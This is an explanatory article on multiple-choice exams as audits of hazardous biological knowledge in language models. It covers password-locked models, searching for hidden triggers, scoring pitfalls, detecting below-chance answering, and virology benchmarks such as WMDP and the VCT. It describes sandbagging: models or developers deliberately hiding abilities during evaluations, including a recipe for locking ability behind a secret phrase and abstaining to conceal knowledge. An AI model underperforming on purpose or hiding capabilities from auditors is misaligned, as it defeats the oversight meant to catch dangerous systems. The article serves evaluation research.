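# Multiple-choice exams as audits of hazardous capabilities in language models

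## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

An audit for hazardous capabilities is an attempt to find out whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could help somebody do serious harm. The companies that build models run such audits, and so do outside evaluators and governments. One of their cheapest tools is the known-answer exam, a test whose writers set the correct answers before the model takes it. These exams are usually multiple choice. Some cover virology and biosecurity, where knowledge might help a person make a biological weapon. Others, such as bar exams and medical licensing exams, were written for people and measure professional ability more broadly. The auditor scores an exam by counting how many of the model's answers match the answer key.

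A high score is fairly easy to interpret. If the model answers most of the questions correctly and has not simply memorised them, it has the knowledge the exam tests. A low score is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether the model is unable to do the task or is able to do it but failed on this occasion, with these instructions.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a score as a lower bound on ability. Suppose a system answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. An evaluator can predict a similar result on further questions from the same set, but users may draw much more ability out of the system than the test revealed. Safety measures therefore have to guard against more than the test has shown. An auditor who wants to declare a model safe needs an upper bound, which the score doesn't provide.

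### Models, prompts and gradients

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in most current systems) that the developer adjusts during training. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. An auditor who has the weights can do more than send prompts and read replies, but most users and many auditors can do only that, through an interface called an API, while the model stays on the developer's computers.

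A harmless multiple-choice question might ask which planet orbits closest to the Sun, with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. The correct answer is B. A standard measure of a model's error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If the model gives B a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. If it gives B a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

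The loss changes smoothly as the weights change, so a computer can calculate how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Together these sensitivities make up the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would most increase the loss. Training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, in small steps over many examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that already works by training it further, often on a small, specialised set of examples.

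The same arithmetic also works on the prompt. Text enters the model as numbers, so an auditor can keep the weights fixed and compute which changes to the prompt would lower the loss. Either calculation needs a right answer to measure the error against, and an exam's answer key supplies one for every question.

### What "hidden" means

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a set of definitions for the gap between what a model can do and what it does. They call their account informal and say they know of no rigorous one.

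- A model **exhibits** a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task.
- It **possesses** a capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.
- A capability is **hidden** from somebody, such as a developer or an auditor, if a prompt exists that would bring it out and that person does not know which prompt it is.

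They illustrate "reasonable" with the task of translating single words from French to English. A prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could then look the words up.

On these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model possesses a capability, but failed prompts, however many, can't rule it out. A capability can also be hidden from one party but not another, for example when the developer knows the prompt and the auditor does not. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition of "possesses" covers what people could exploit through an API but omits abilities that appear only after easy fine-tuning, which matter a good deal if anyone outside the company obtains the weights.

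Researchers use the word elicitation for any method of getting a model to show an ability it already has. Prompting, the most common method, can fail even when nobody intends it to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In the discussion under Roger's 2023 post *Password-locked models*, one participant says that worked examples in the prompt are a poor way to elicit list sorting from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

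The failure can also be deliberate. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. A developer might design a model to do it, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, a comparison made by Greenblatt and colleagues. A sufficiently capable model might also do it on its own, if it could recognise an evaluation and had goals that a good score would endanger. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that outside evaluators may worry that somebody has tweaked a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant ability. METR advises making an active effort at elicitation, which makes this sort of gaming harder.

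### The password-locked model

An auditor can't tell how much of an ordinary model's ability an elicitation method has missed, because nobody knows the model's true level of ability. In *Password-locked models*, Fabien Roger (2023), then working at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposed hiding an ability on purpose and testing whether evaluators could recover it. A password-locked model performs well only when a secret phrase is in the prompt. The researcher who knows the phrase can measure the real ability and compare it with what an evaluator finds without the phrase.

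In his own example, Roger tried to make small open models seem unable to do long sums unless the prompt contained the password, a bland sentence about having watched a 3D film. He trained them on sums of one-digit numbers, with the working written out. The training answers were always right for sums of two to six numbers. For sums of seven to ten numbers, they were right only if the prompt contained the password; otherwise the working left out every number after the sixth. Half of the training examples included the password.

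Greenblatt and colleagues later gave the recipe a general form. Each problem *x* enters the training data in two versions:

- *x* alone, paired with an answer from a weak model;
- password + *x* + password, paired with an answer from a strong model.

The locked model learns to imitate both. Krasheninnikov (2024) said in a talk on the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, that the password "could be anything really". According to Roger, it could even be a certain kind of sentence structure, which an auditor would be unlikely to think of trying.

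Roger expected locked models to look much weaker than they were when evaluators relied on prompting. He thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers, would sometimes fail to reveal their abilities, but that fine-tuning on high-quality answers would reveal them. He presented these as beliefs he had partly tested, on small models. Later experiments, including his own, have mostly supported the claim about fine-tuning. He concluded that API access is not enough to evaluate a model whose maker is trying to game the rules, and he thought tighter regulation would give companies a motive to do so.

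One reader asked why anyone would train a password lock into a model. A company could instead keep a good model and a bad one, and write a few lines of code to check for the password and choose which model gets each query. Someone replied that an inspector would see that code but would find nothing to read if the lock were inside the weights. If the company then deleted its training data, the reply went on, the inspector would have no way of knowing about the lock. Nobody in the thread offered evidence that the lock would be undetectable, and another comment suggested a way the claim might be false.

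### The 2023 exchange

The idea of using exams for a gradient search comes from that comment, at least in this setting. The commenter approached Roger's post from research on Trojans, also known as backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. Researchers already had methods for searching for triggers. Entrants in a competition that year, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), received a language model containing thousands of Trojans and had to discover the triggers.

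The commenter suggested training a second network to tell locked models from unlocked ones by examining their weights or internal activity, and also suggested searching for the password itself. Searching for a Trojan usually means looking for a small pattern that produces the same output when added to any input, but the password would be a pattern that raises the model's test scores when added to any question. The commenter thought finding it might require substantially different methods, since most Trojans in the literature did something simple, such as producing a fixed string of text.

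Roger asked whether these methods would carry over from easy questions, where people have good answers, to hard ones, where they can at best recognise a good answer. He expected trouble with the hard ones, because a search that follows the gradient has no gradient to follow until it happens to find some high-quality answers.

The commenter agreed that this gap was important but thought auditors could do much of their work despite it, because many of the most worrying abilities can be tested with questions whose answers people already know. An auditor can test for biological risk with multiple-choice questions about virology and wet-lab protocols (procedures for handling biological or chemical materials), and for general ability by giving the model the bar exam, a medical licensing exam or the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter wrote that such tests "capture much of the concerning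 behavior that regulators might audit a model for". Because the target answers are available, gradient-based methods could help find the password or another prompt that works equally well.

The Olympiad fits the argument less well than the rest of the list because its problems call for written proofs, which a grader has to judge, rather than a single letter that can be checked against a key. The commenter suggested training a model to score such answers and searching for prompts that produce high-scoring ones, but admitted that these techniques "are not always very strong".

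Roger questioned how useful the search was. "Behavior evaluations look easy to me when you have high quality answers," he wrote, because the auditor then doesn't need the password. The auditor fine-tunes the model on some of the exam questions with their correct answers, then tests it on the rest. The model hasn't trained on these held-out questions, so it can't have learned their answers from the fine-tuning. If training on 700 of 1,000 questions raises the score on the other 300 from near chance (25%, with four options and one correct answer) to 80%, then the ability was either present all along or very easy to add.

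Roger took this approach from Evan Hubinger's post *When can we trust model evaluations?*, which sorts evaluations by whether and how the evaluator trains the model first. He argued that it did not matter very much which of the two explanations was right, because a model that could build bioweapons after slight fine-tuning would be dangerous either way, especially if its weights might leak. He was interested in the case without good answers, where this shortcut is not available.

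But he conceded that detecting a lock looked difficult, even with good answers available. He also allowed that finding the password might matter more than passing a fine-tuning test when the concern is misuse or a company that games its benchmarks. He added that a prompt that gets a model to do dangerous work would probably persuade policy makers more than a demonstration that the model can do some after fine-tuning. The commenter found all of this reasonable, agreed that the case without answers was also interesting, and said that the existing methods for it were weak.

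The two of them ended closer together than they began, and still differed mostly over which fact an auditor is trying to establish. Fine-tuning shows what a model could do if someone retrained it, while a prompt shows what it can already do for anyone who types the right words. Of the two, the prompt meets the definition of "possesses" that Roger and his co-authors adopted a year later. A company accused of hiding an ability could respond to a fine-tuning result by saying that the auditor had taught the model something new, but that would be harder to argue if a short password had unlocked the ability.

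The commenter had also suggested a first experiment, which was to train a model to sandbag a standard benchmark unless a password is present, then try to find the password. Greenblatt and colleagues built models much like this but tried to unlock them by fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* later came closer to the original suggestion by testing locked models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and trying several ways to unlock them, including prompting.

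The commenter's argument depends on three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the other two hold:

- **Exams cover much of the hazard.** If what regulators fear is mostly practical skill, or long pieces of work that no answer key can mark, then even a perfect search on exam questions would miss it.
- **Known answers make a search possible.** The answer key supplies a loss and the loss supplies a gradient, but a gradient tells the searcher only about small changes, and the password may be nowhere near the starting point.
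- **The search finds what is hidden.** It might fail against a well-made lock, and the auditor would then be back with an ambiguous low score. It might also succeed too easily, by producing a prompt that works like the French–English dictionary and supplies knowledge the model never had.

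## How is a multiple-choice exam scored, and what can distort the score?

All three of those claims rely on exam scores, and a score depends partly on how the auditor marks the answers. A language model produces token probabilities, which the auditor can turn into a choice in more than one way.

### Marking by probability and marking by written answer

Letter-probability marking uses the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, used a common version of the method. The prompt contained the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The organisers computed the model's probability of continuing with each letter and counted the most likely letter as its choice. Because they scored only the letter, the length of an option made no difference.

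Cloze marking also uses probabilities but leaves the options out of the prompt. The auditor appends the text of each option to the question in turn and computes how likely the model is to produce it. A longer answer tends to have a lower total probability because it contains more tokens, so auditors often correct for length.

In written-answer marking, the model replies in words, usually after some reasoning, and the auditor reads off the final choice. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, told models to end with a line giving exactly one letter. An outside auditor may have to use this method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, used probabilities to mark open-weight models but used written answers for closed models because their probabilities were not accessible.

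The planet question from the previous section shows how the methods can mark the same model differently. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 0.30 to A (Venus), 0.25 to B (Mercury), 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.35 to the word "The". Letter-probability marking compares only the four letters, so it takes A as the model's answer and marks it wrong. But if the model writes out a reply, it will probably begin with "The", list the planets in order from the Sun and conclude that the answer is B, which would be marked right.

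*My Answer is C* (2024) compared two ways of scoring models trained to follow instructions, by the probabilities of the first token and by the written answer. It found that the probabilities were a very poor guide to what the models went on to write, and that they favoured particular options more than the written answers did. In *Look at the Text* (2024), models generally scored higher on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, when they were graded on their written answers.

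*My Answer is C* raises particular doubts about questions on sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse. Most exams on hazardous knowledge consist of such questions. A model that refuses to answer a virology question gets no mark for its written reply, even if it knows the answer. Letter-probability marking compares the probabilities of the answer letters despite the refusal, so it may detect knowledge that the written reply conceals, but those probabilities may not mean much if the model was about to refuse. An auditor with access to the probabilities can use both methods and examine the questions where the results differ.

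The choice of method can even reverse a conclusion. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied what happens to small models when developers store their weights at lower precision to save memory. They gave one model the same 2,000 questions before and after compression and marked the answers in several ways:

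| Marking method | Change in score after compression |
|---|---|
| Cloze, corrected for length | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, not corrected for length | +0.8 points |
| Letter probabilities, options in their original order | −13.6 points |
| Letter probabilities, averaged over two option orders | −7.3 points |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the second. Someone who used only one method could have confidently reported that compression improved the model, or that it made it worse. All the models in the study had fewer than two billion parameters (weights), and models that small often score close to chance, where a slight preference for one letter greatly affects the score. Larger models' scores probably depend less on the method. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models under several marking schemes and found that, within a model family, larger models and those that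 reason before answering were more consistent across schemes.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. To correct for this, suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with *c* options per question. Its expected score *p* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*. Solving for *k* gives the standard correction:

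*k* = (*p* − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*)

A score of 40% on four-option questions gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, so the model knows about 20% of the answers.

Negative marking, a scheme used in school and university exams, also corrects for guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* describes a version that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts 1/(*c* − 1) for a wrong one and gives nothing for a skipped question. With four options (*c* = 4), a blind guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right scores 40 − 60/3 = 20, which matches the formula.

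The two differ only when a model can decline to answer. Strong GPT models rarely declined, whereas Command-R+, an older open-weight model, did so often. Admitting ignorance is less helpful in an audit than in a classroom, because a model can abstain to conceal hazardous knowledge. A hazard exam should therefore normally require an answer to every question.

Both corrections assume that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random from all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, will score 50% on average. The formula will then estimate that it can identify a third of the answers, although it can only narrow each question down to two options. Elimination scoring, another scheme in *Check The Scoreboard*, measures this partial knowledge by having the model mark which options are wrong.

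### Error bars

An exam is a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

A score of 50% on 107 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5 points either way, or roughly 40% to 60%. A score of 70% on 1,273 questions, the length of one public biology exam discussed below, has a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of about 2.5 points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, and expert questions are expensive to write.

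The margin of error grows when an auditor compares two scores. If two models take separate 107-question exams and each scores around 50%, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 13 points. The auditor can make a more precise comparison by giving both models the same questions and counting only those that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 20 questions right that the original got wrong, and gets 6 wrong that the original got right. Its net gain is 14 out of 107, or 13 points. If fine-tuning made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Abbas and colleagues made all their comparisons this way.

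Error bars account only for sampling error. A bad answer key or a flawed marking method distorts the score just as much on 10,000 questions as on 100, so a long exam can produce a wrong score with narrow error bars.

### Scores below chance

Suppose a model answers 14 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Blind guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The model's score is 11 below that average, or about two and a half standard deviations. The probability of getting 14 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.5%.

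A model that scores well below 25% on a four-option exam is either unlucky or avoiding the right answers, which it can't do without some information about what they are. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers, deliberately gets those questions wrong and guesses on the rest, its expected score is (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 14% would then mean it knows roughly 44% of the answers.

Psychologists use the same reasoning when they suspect someone of malingering (faking an illness or impairment). They might show pictures to a patient who claims to have lost all memory, then present pairs of pictures and ask which one in each pair the patient has seen before. A person with no memory of the pictures would choose correctly about half the time. On 50 pairs, blind guessing gives 17 or fewer correct answers less than 2% of the time, so a patient who scores that badly has probably recognised the pictures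 and chosen the wrong ones.

Exams with four options are worse at detecting deliberate failure than exams with two. Suppose a test-taker knows 30 answers out of 100, gets all of those wrong on purpose and guesses the rest. With two options, the expected score is 35, which is three standard deviations below the chance score of 50. With four, it is 17.5, only 1.7 standard deviations below the chance score of 25. An auditor who mainly wants to catch deliberate failure might therefore prefer two-option questions, though they measure knowledge less well because guessing produces more correct answers.

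A model can also score below chance without sandbagging. Some wrong options are attractive, and a model with partial knowledge may choose them consistently. Land and Bikel note that this can push a model's chance of matching the key below the guessing rate. A model that always answers A will score the share of questions whose key is A, which might be 14% in a badly balanced exam. A mistake in the marking software can also produce a score below chance. The auditor should therefore shuffle the options, check the key and repeat the test before concluding that a model is sandbagging. Auditors who run hundreds of exams should also expect one or two results this low by luck alone.

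Fakers who understand the test aim for chance, so psychologists treat a score well below chance as strong evidence of faking but don't treat the lack of one as evidence of honesty. A model could score 25% on a four-option exam because it knows nothing, because it cannot handle the format, or because it knows every answer but picks letters at random. The total score also wouldn't distinguish a password-locked model from one that really is weak.

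The pattern of answers might expose deliberate underperformance when the total score doesn't. A weak model usually does better on easy questions than on hard ones, but a model that picks at random does equally badly on both. This check would catch only crude faking, since a locked model that has learned to imitate a weak model may also reproduce its pattern of mistakes.

### Option order

Some models prefer a particular letter or position, regardless of which option is there. In the compression study, the measured loss shrank from 13.6 to 7.3 points when Abbas and colleagues averaged over two orders of the options to offset this preference. A small test in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 3.5, a leading model of 2024, ten questions with the options in ten different orders. Both the order and the choice of wrong options had a large influence on how often the model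 was right.

Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the options. *Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a school science exam with the options shuffled. Shuffling changed the models' ranking less than switching to schemes such as elimination scoring did. But that exam was easy for most of the models, and a model is more likely to default to a particular letter on questions it can't answer.

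The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different positions and average the results. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once, so the exam requires asking four times as many questions. Shuffling also breaks questions whose options refer to each other. One question in the biology exam discussed below has "Both A and C" as its fourth option, which makes no sense once A and C have moved. Averaging doesn't settle which marking method to use, either. Abbas and colleagues averaged over all the rotations and still found that cloze and letter-probability marking gave conflicting results on the effect of compression.

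### Answering without the question

Exam writers often put more care into the right answer than into the wrong ones, so the right one may be longer, more specific or more carefully qualified. A model that uses these clues can score well without the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public exam on knowledge related to weapons. The models saw the four options for each of the 1,273 questions but not the questions themselves. They scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the chance level. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the exam. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Choosing the longest option every time, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%.

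Memorised questions probably don't explain this. The best of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside as "shortcut" questions and called the remaining 868 the "robust" set. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions. The scores below, rounded to whole percentages, show how much the result depends on which version is used. The last two rows are for models they trained themselves, one on ordinary data and the other on data from which they had removed documents containing terms linked to hazardous biology.

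| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 89 | 65 | 46 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 70 | 87 | 61 | 50 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 64 | 86 | 54 | 38 |
| Trained on ordinary data | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 |
| Trained on filtered data | 40 | 49 | 35 | 24 |

The problem is clearest in the model trained on filtered data, which contained little of the relevant biology. The model scored at chance with cloze marking but 40% on the full multiple-choice exam. The guessing correction would turn that 40% into knowledge of 20% of the answers, because it wrongly assumes that the model's guesses were blind.

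Some of a model's correct answers on the shortcut questions may still reflect real knowledge. On many of these questions, the right option is a true statement about biology and the others are false, so a virologist, or a model that knows virology, could often choose correctly without seeing the question. Removing the shortcut questions therefore discards some answers based on knowledge along with the guesses. The ordinary model also beat the filtered one by 24 points on the shortcut questions, a wider gap than on the robust ones, which suggests that knowledge of biology helps there too.

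Cloze marking prevents a model from comparing the options, but it has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues had to call the model four times for each question. They also dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those asking which of the following is most dangerous. A low cloze score may also partly reflect wording, because a model can have learned a fact and still give a low probability to the exam writer's phrasing of it.

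An auditor can also remove the options and have the model write a free-text answer, which a person or another model then compares with the key. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the grader can make mistakes, whereas a letter either matches the key or doesn't. Land and Bikel describe a geometry puzzle from a test of AI judges, where a response reached the correct answer, 4, but wrote it as "bold 4" because the instructions had asked for bold type. The grading model extracted "bold" as the answer and marked it wrong. Expert graders would avoid that sort of mistake, but paying them would remove much of the exam's cost advantage.

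### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key penalise models that know the subject. If 5% of an exam's keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. An auditor who uses the key to guide training or a gradient search will also reward wrong answers on the miskeyed questions.

Land and Bikel looked for such errors with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In their version, the probability that a model matches the key on a given question is

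*g* + (*d* − *g*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* controls how steeply. The floor, *g*, allows for guessing. The ceiling, *d*, is the probability that an extremely able model would match the answer key, and it should be close to 1 for a sound question.

Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to choose the keyed answer, which is a reason to check the key. They applied this method to seven sets of questions, using answers from 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear verdict were judged to have a wrong key. Most verdicts came from another language model, GPT-5.4, though Land and Bikel checked many of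 the flagged questions by hand.

One of the wrong keys is for a school arithmetic question about how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key gives 150, and 240 isn't among the options. The error came from an older set of maths problems, and whoever converted the set to multiple choice copied the error.

Another defective question comes from the virology part of MMLU. It asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and it originally had four options. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, used a language model to add six more options meant to be wrong. One of them describes cells bursting, which textbooks cite just as often as the keyed answer. Land and Bikel classed the question as subjective rather than wrongly keyed, because both answers are defensible. The original version avoided this problem because its four options included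 only one of the two answers.

It is unclear how common such defects are in hazard exams, because the audit did not include WMDP or the specialist virology exams. The method also struggles with very difficult questions. It flagged six of the 165 questions it fitted from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel assumed that the answer keys for those six were right and that the strong models had chosen a plausible wrong answer. The models' answers alone can't show whether the answer key or the models are wrong, so experts have to recheck the disputed questions.

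### Leaked questions

Once an exam is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well because it has memorized the answers.

Wrong answer keys offer one way to detect memorisation. A model that can answer the questions correctly should differ from a wrong key, but a model that has memorised the exam will match it. Land and Bikel tested reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers, and found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the keys they had flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The questions asked which of several responses was better, so this was not a factual exam. The model's developer trained it on 40 million comparisons from public sources, but Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because that data is not available. They treat the result as a reason to investigate,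 since a model tuned too closely to a benchmark would produce much the same result.

Practice with the multiple-choice format seems to make less difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out hazardous biology. Scores on the robust WMDP-Bio questions rose by only about two points.

Leaked questions can distort a hazard audit's score in either direction. A model that has only memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. But a developer who has the questions can also train a model to fail them, which is the kind of tampering METR warns about.

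Keeping the questions secret makes both problems less likely, but outsiders then can't look for shortcuts or wrong keys the way O'Brien and colleagues and Land and Bikel did with public exams. Land and Bikel's method works best with answers from dozens of models, and an auditor who restricts access to the exam may never collect that many. Using the exam can also expose it, because every question passes through the developer's systems unless the auditor runs the model on its own computers. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer not to keep a copy must pay experts to write new questions.

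## Which virology and biosecurity exams are used, and how do models score on them?

Several of the exams that developers use to test for biological risk come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. An older public exam, WMDP, came from a larger group and also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. The exams differ in how close their questions are to practical laboratory work and in how strictly auditors mark the answers, so a score of 50% would be poor on one exam and far above expert level on another.

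### WMDP

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, each with four options. The released set has 3,668, including the 1,273 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues searched for shortcuts. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The exam cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question.

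The questions are based on threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. The biology threat model divides an attacker's work into stages, from the first idea through design, building and testing, and these stages guided the choice of what to ask about.

A public exam can't include questions about the dangerous details, because the answer key would help attackers. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about related knowledge. Some questions cover precursors, which a person would have to know first. Others cover neighbours, which are on the same topic as the sensitive material but stop short of it. The rest cover components, such as a cyberweapon's trigger, payload or way of spreading, each tested separately. They also removed anything covered by US export controls. They say the questions about building a biological agent mostly concern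 things that an unskilled person could easily find online.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan. The inference from a low score holds only if the model answered as well as it could, which a password-locked model would not do. Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to measure unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

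Leading models soon scored so high on WMDP that it has little room left to show differences between them. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. WMDP is still useful for research on small models and on unlearning.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure troubleshooting, which depends more on practical experience than on textbook facts. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

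According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with at least a year of graduate research (almost six on average) submitted more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited them, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio also dropped any questions that non-experts answered using web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio counts 68 contributing experts, whereas AI Frontiers mentions 57 virologists.

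SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, and every technique in the exam is standard in legitimate research. A high score therefore shows virology skills that a person could use to make a vaccine or to do harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, describes the usual marking rule. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

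A harmless question of this kind might offer four statements:

- (A) Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun.
- (B) Venus is hotter than Mercury.
- (C) Mars has two moons.
- (D) Earth is the largest planet.

The correct answer is A, B and C. A model that picks only A and C has judged three of the four statements correctly but scores zero.

This rule makes the scores look low. Suppose each question has seven statements and a test-taker has the same chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. A test-taker who judges 81% of statements correctly will get 0.81⁷, or about 23%, of the questions right. One who judges 92% correctly will get about 56%, so a modest improvement in judging single statements can more than double the score.

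Guessing also matters much less than on WMDP. Four statements have 16 possible true-or-false combinations and ten have 1,024, so the chance level is at most about 6% and usually far lower. Scores therefore don't need to be corrected for guessing, but auditors also lose one check for sandbagging, because a score can't fall noticeably below a chance level that is already close to zero. They could recover the check by scoring each true-or-false statement separately, which would raise the chance level to 50%.

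### The virologists' 22%

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT, even though SecureBio gave them only questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published its results in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole exam and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, though no exam could show this until more than a year later.

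The virologists' score of 22.1% is a little less surprising given the conditions they worked under. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. But virologists usually solve such problems by asking colleagues, as SecureBio itself points out, so a laboratory group would presumably do better.

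Zhang and colleagues also tested ten people without a scientific background. They could use the internet but not language models, and they had up to 90 minutes per question. They scored 5.1% on the VCT, which suggests that SecureBio succeeded in making the answers hard to look up.

The low expert score is also a reason to question the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio attributes the score to individual experts being worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, which models reproduce well because they have read so widely. This is plausible, but some of the keyed answers may also be wrong or depend on the habits of a particular laboratory. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and said these had made it think about how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

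SecureBio has since revised the exam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 version, VCT-V2, with 279 questions, but the AI developer doesn't explain why the number fell from 322. Questions with images fell from 221 to 172, while text-only ones rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have written or reworked some questions as well as dropping others. It may have dropped some partly because their answers were disputed. The difficulty seems about the same, at least for Astra, which scored 57.8% on the old version and 57.7% on the new one when SecureBio tested it for OpenAI.

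### Two private exams

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is more directly related to the hazard than the VCT because its questions cover laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. The current version has 100 text-only questions, which subject experts wrote and checked. Auditors mark them by the same all-or-nothing rule. Reflection reports that SecureBio's reference score for human performance is 31%, which is higher than the median expert's score on questions from their own field. The non-scientists in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 10.4%.

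World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that very few people have. It contains 96 questions in 46 research scenarios, and models must answer in writing. Each question has a reference explanation and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and which mistakes count against it. WCB is a known-answer exam, but someone has to judge whether each answer satisfies the rubric. The reference point is 14%, which is above the average score of PhD biologists.

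Reflection had three language models mark WCB by majority vote. Versions of all three were also among the 13 models taking the exam, so each helped to mark its own answers. Reflection hid the rubrics from the models during testing, but a marker could still give higher marks to answers written in its own style.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists HPCT and WCB among its non-public exams. LAB-Bench is public, and during the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants came across some of its questions posted in full online.

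### ProtocolQA

LAB-Bench is a collection of tests of practical biology research, and ProtocolQA is the part about laboratory procedures. Each ProtocolQA question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added and describes the failed result. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. A harmless equivalent would be a bread recipe that tells the baker to mix the yeast with boiling water, followed by a report that the loaf didn't rise.

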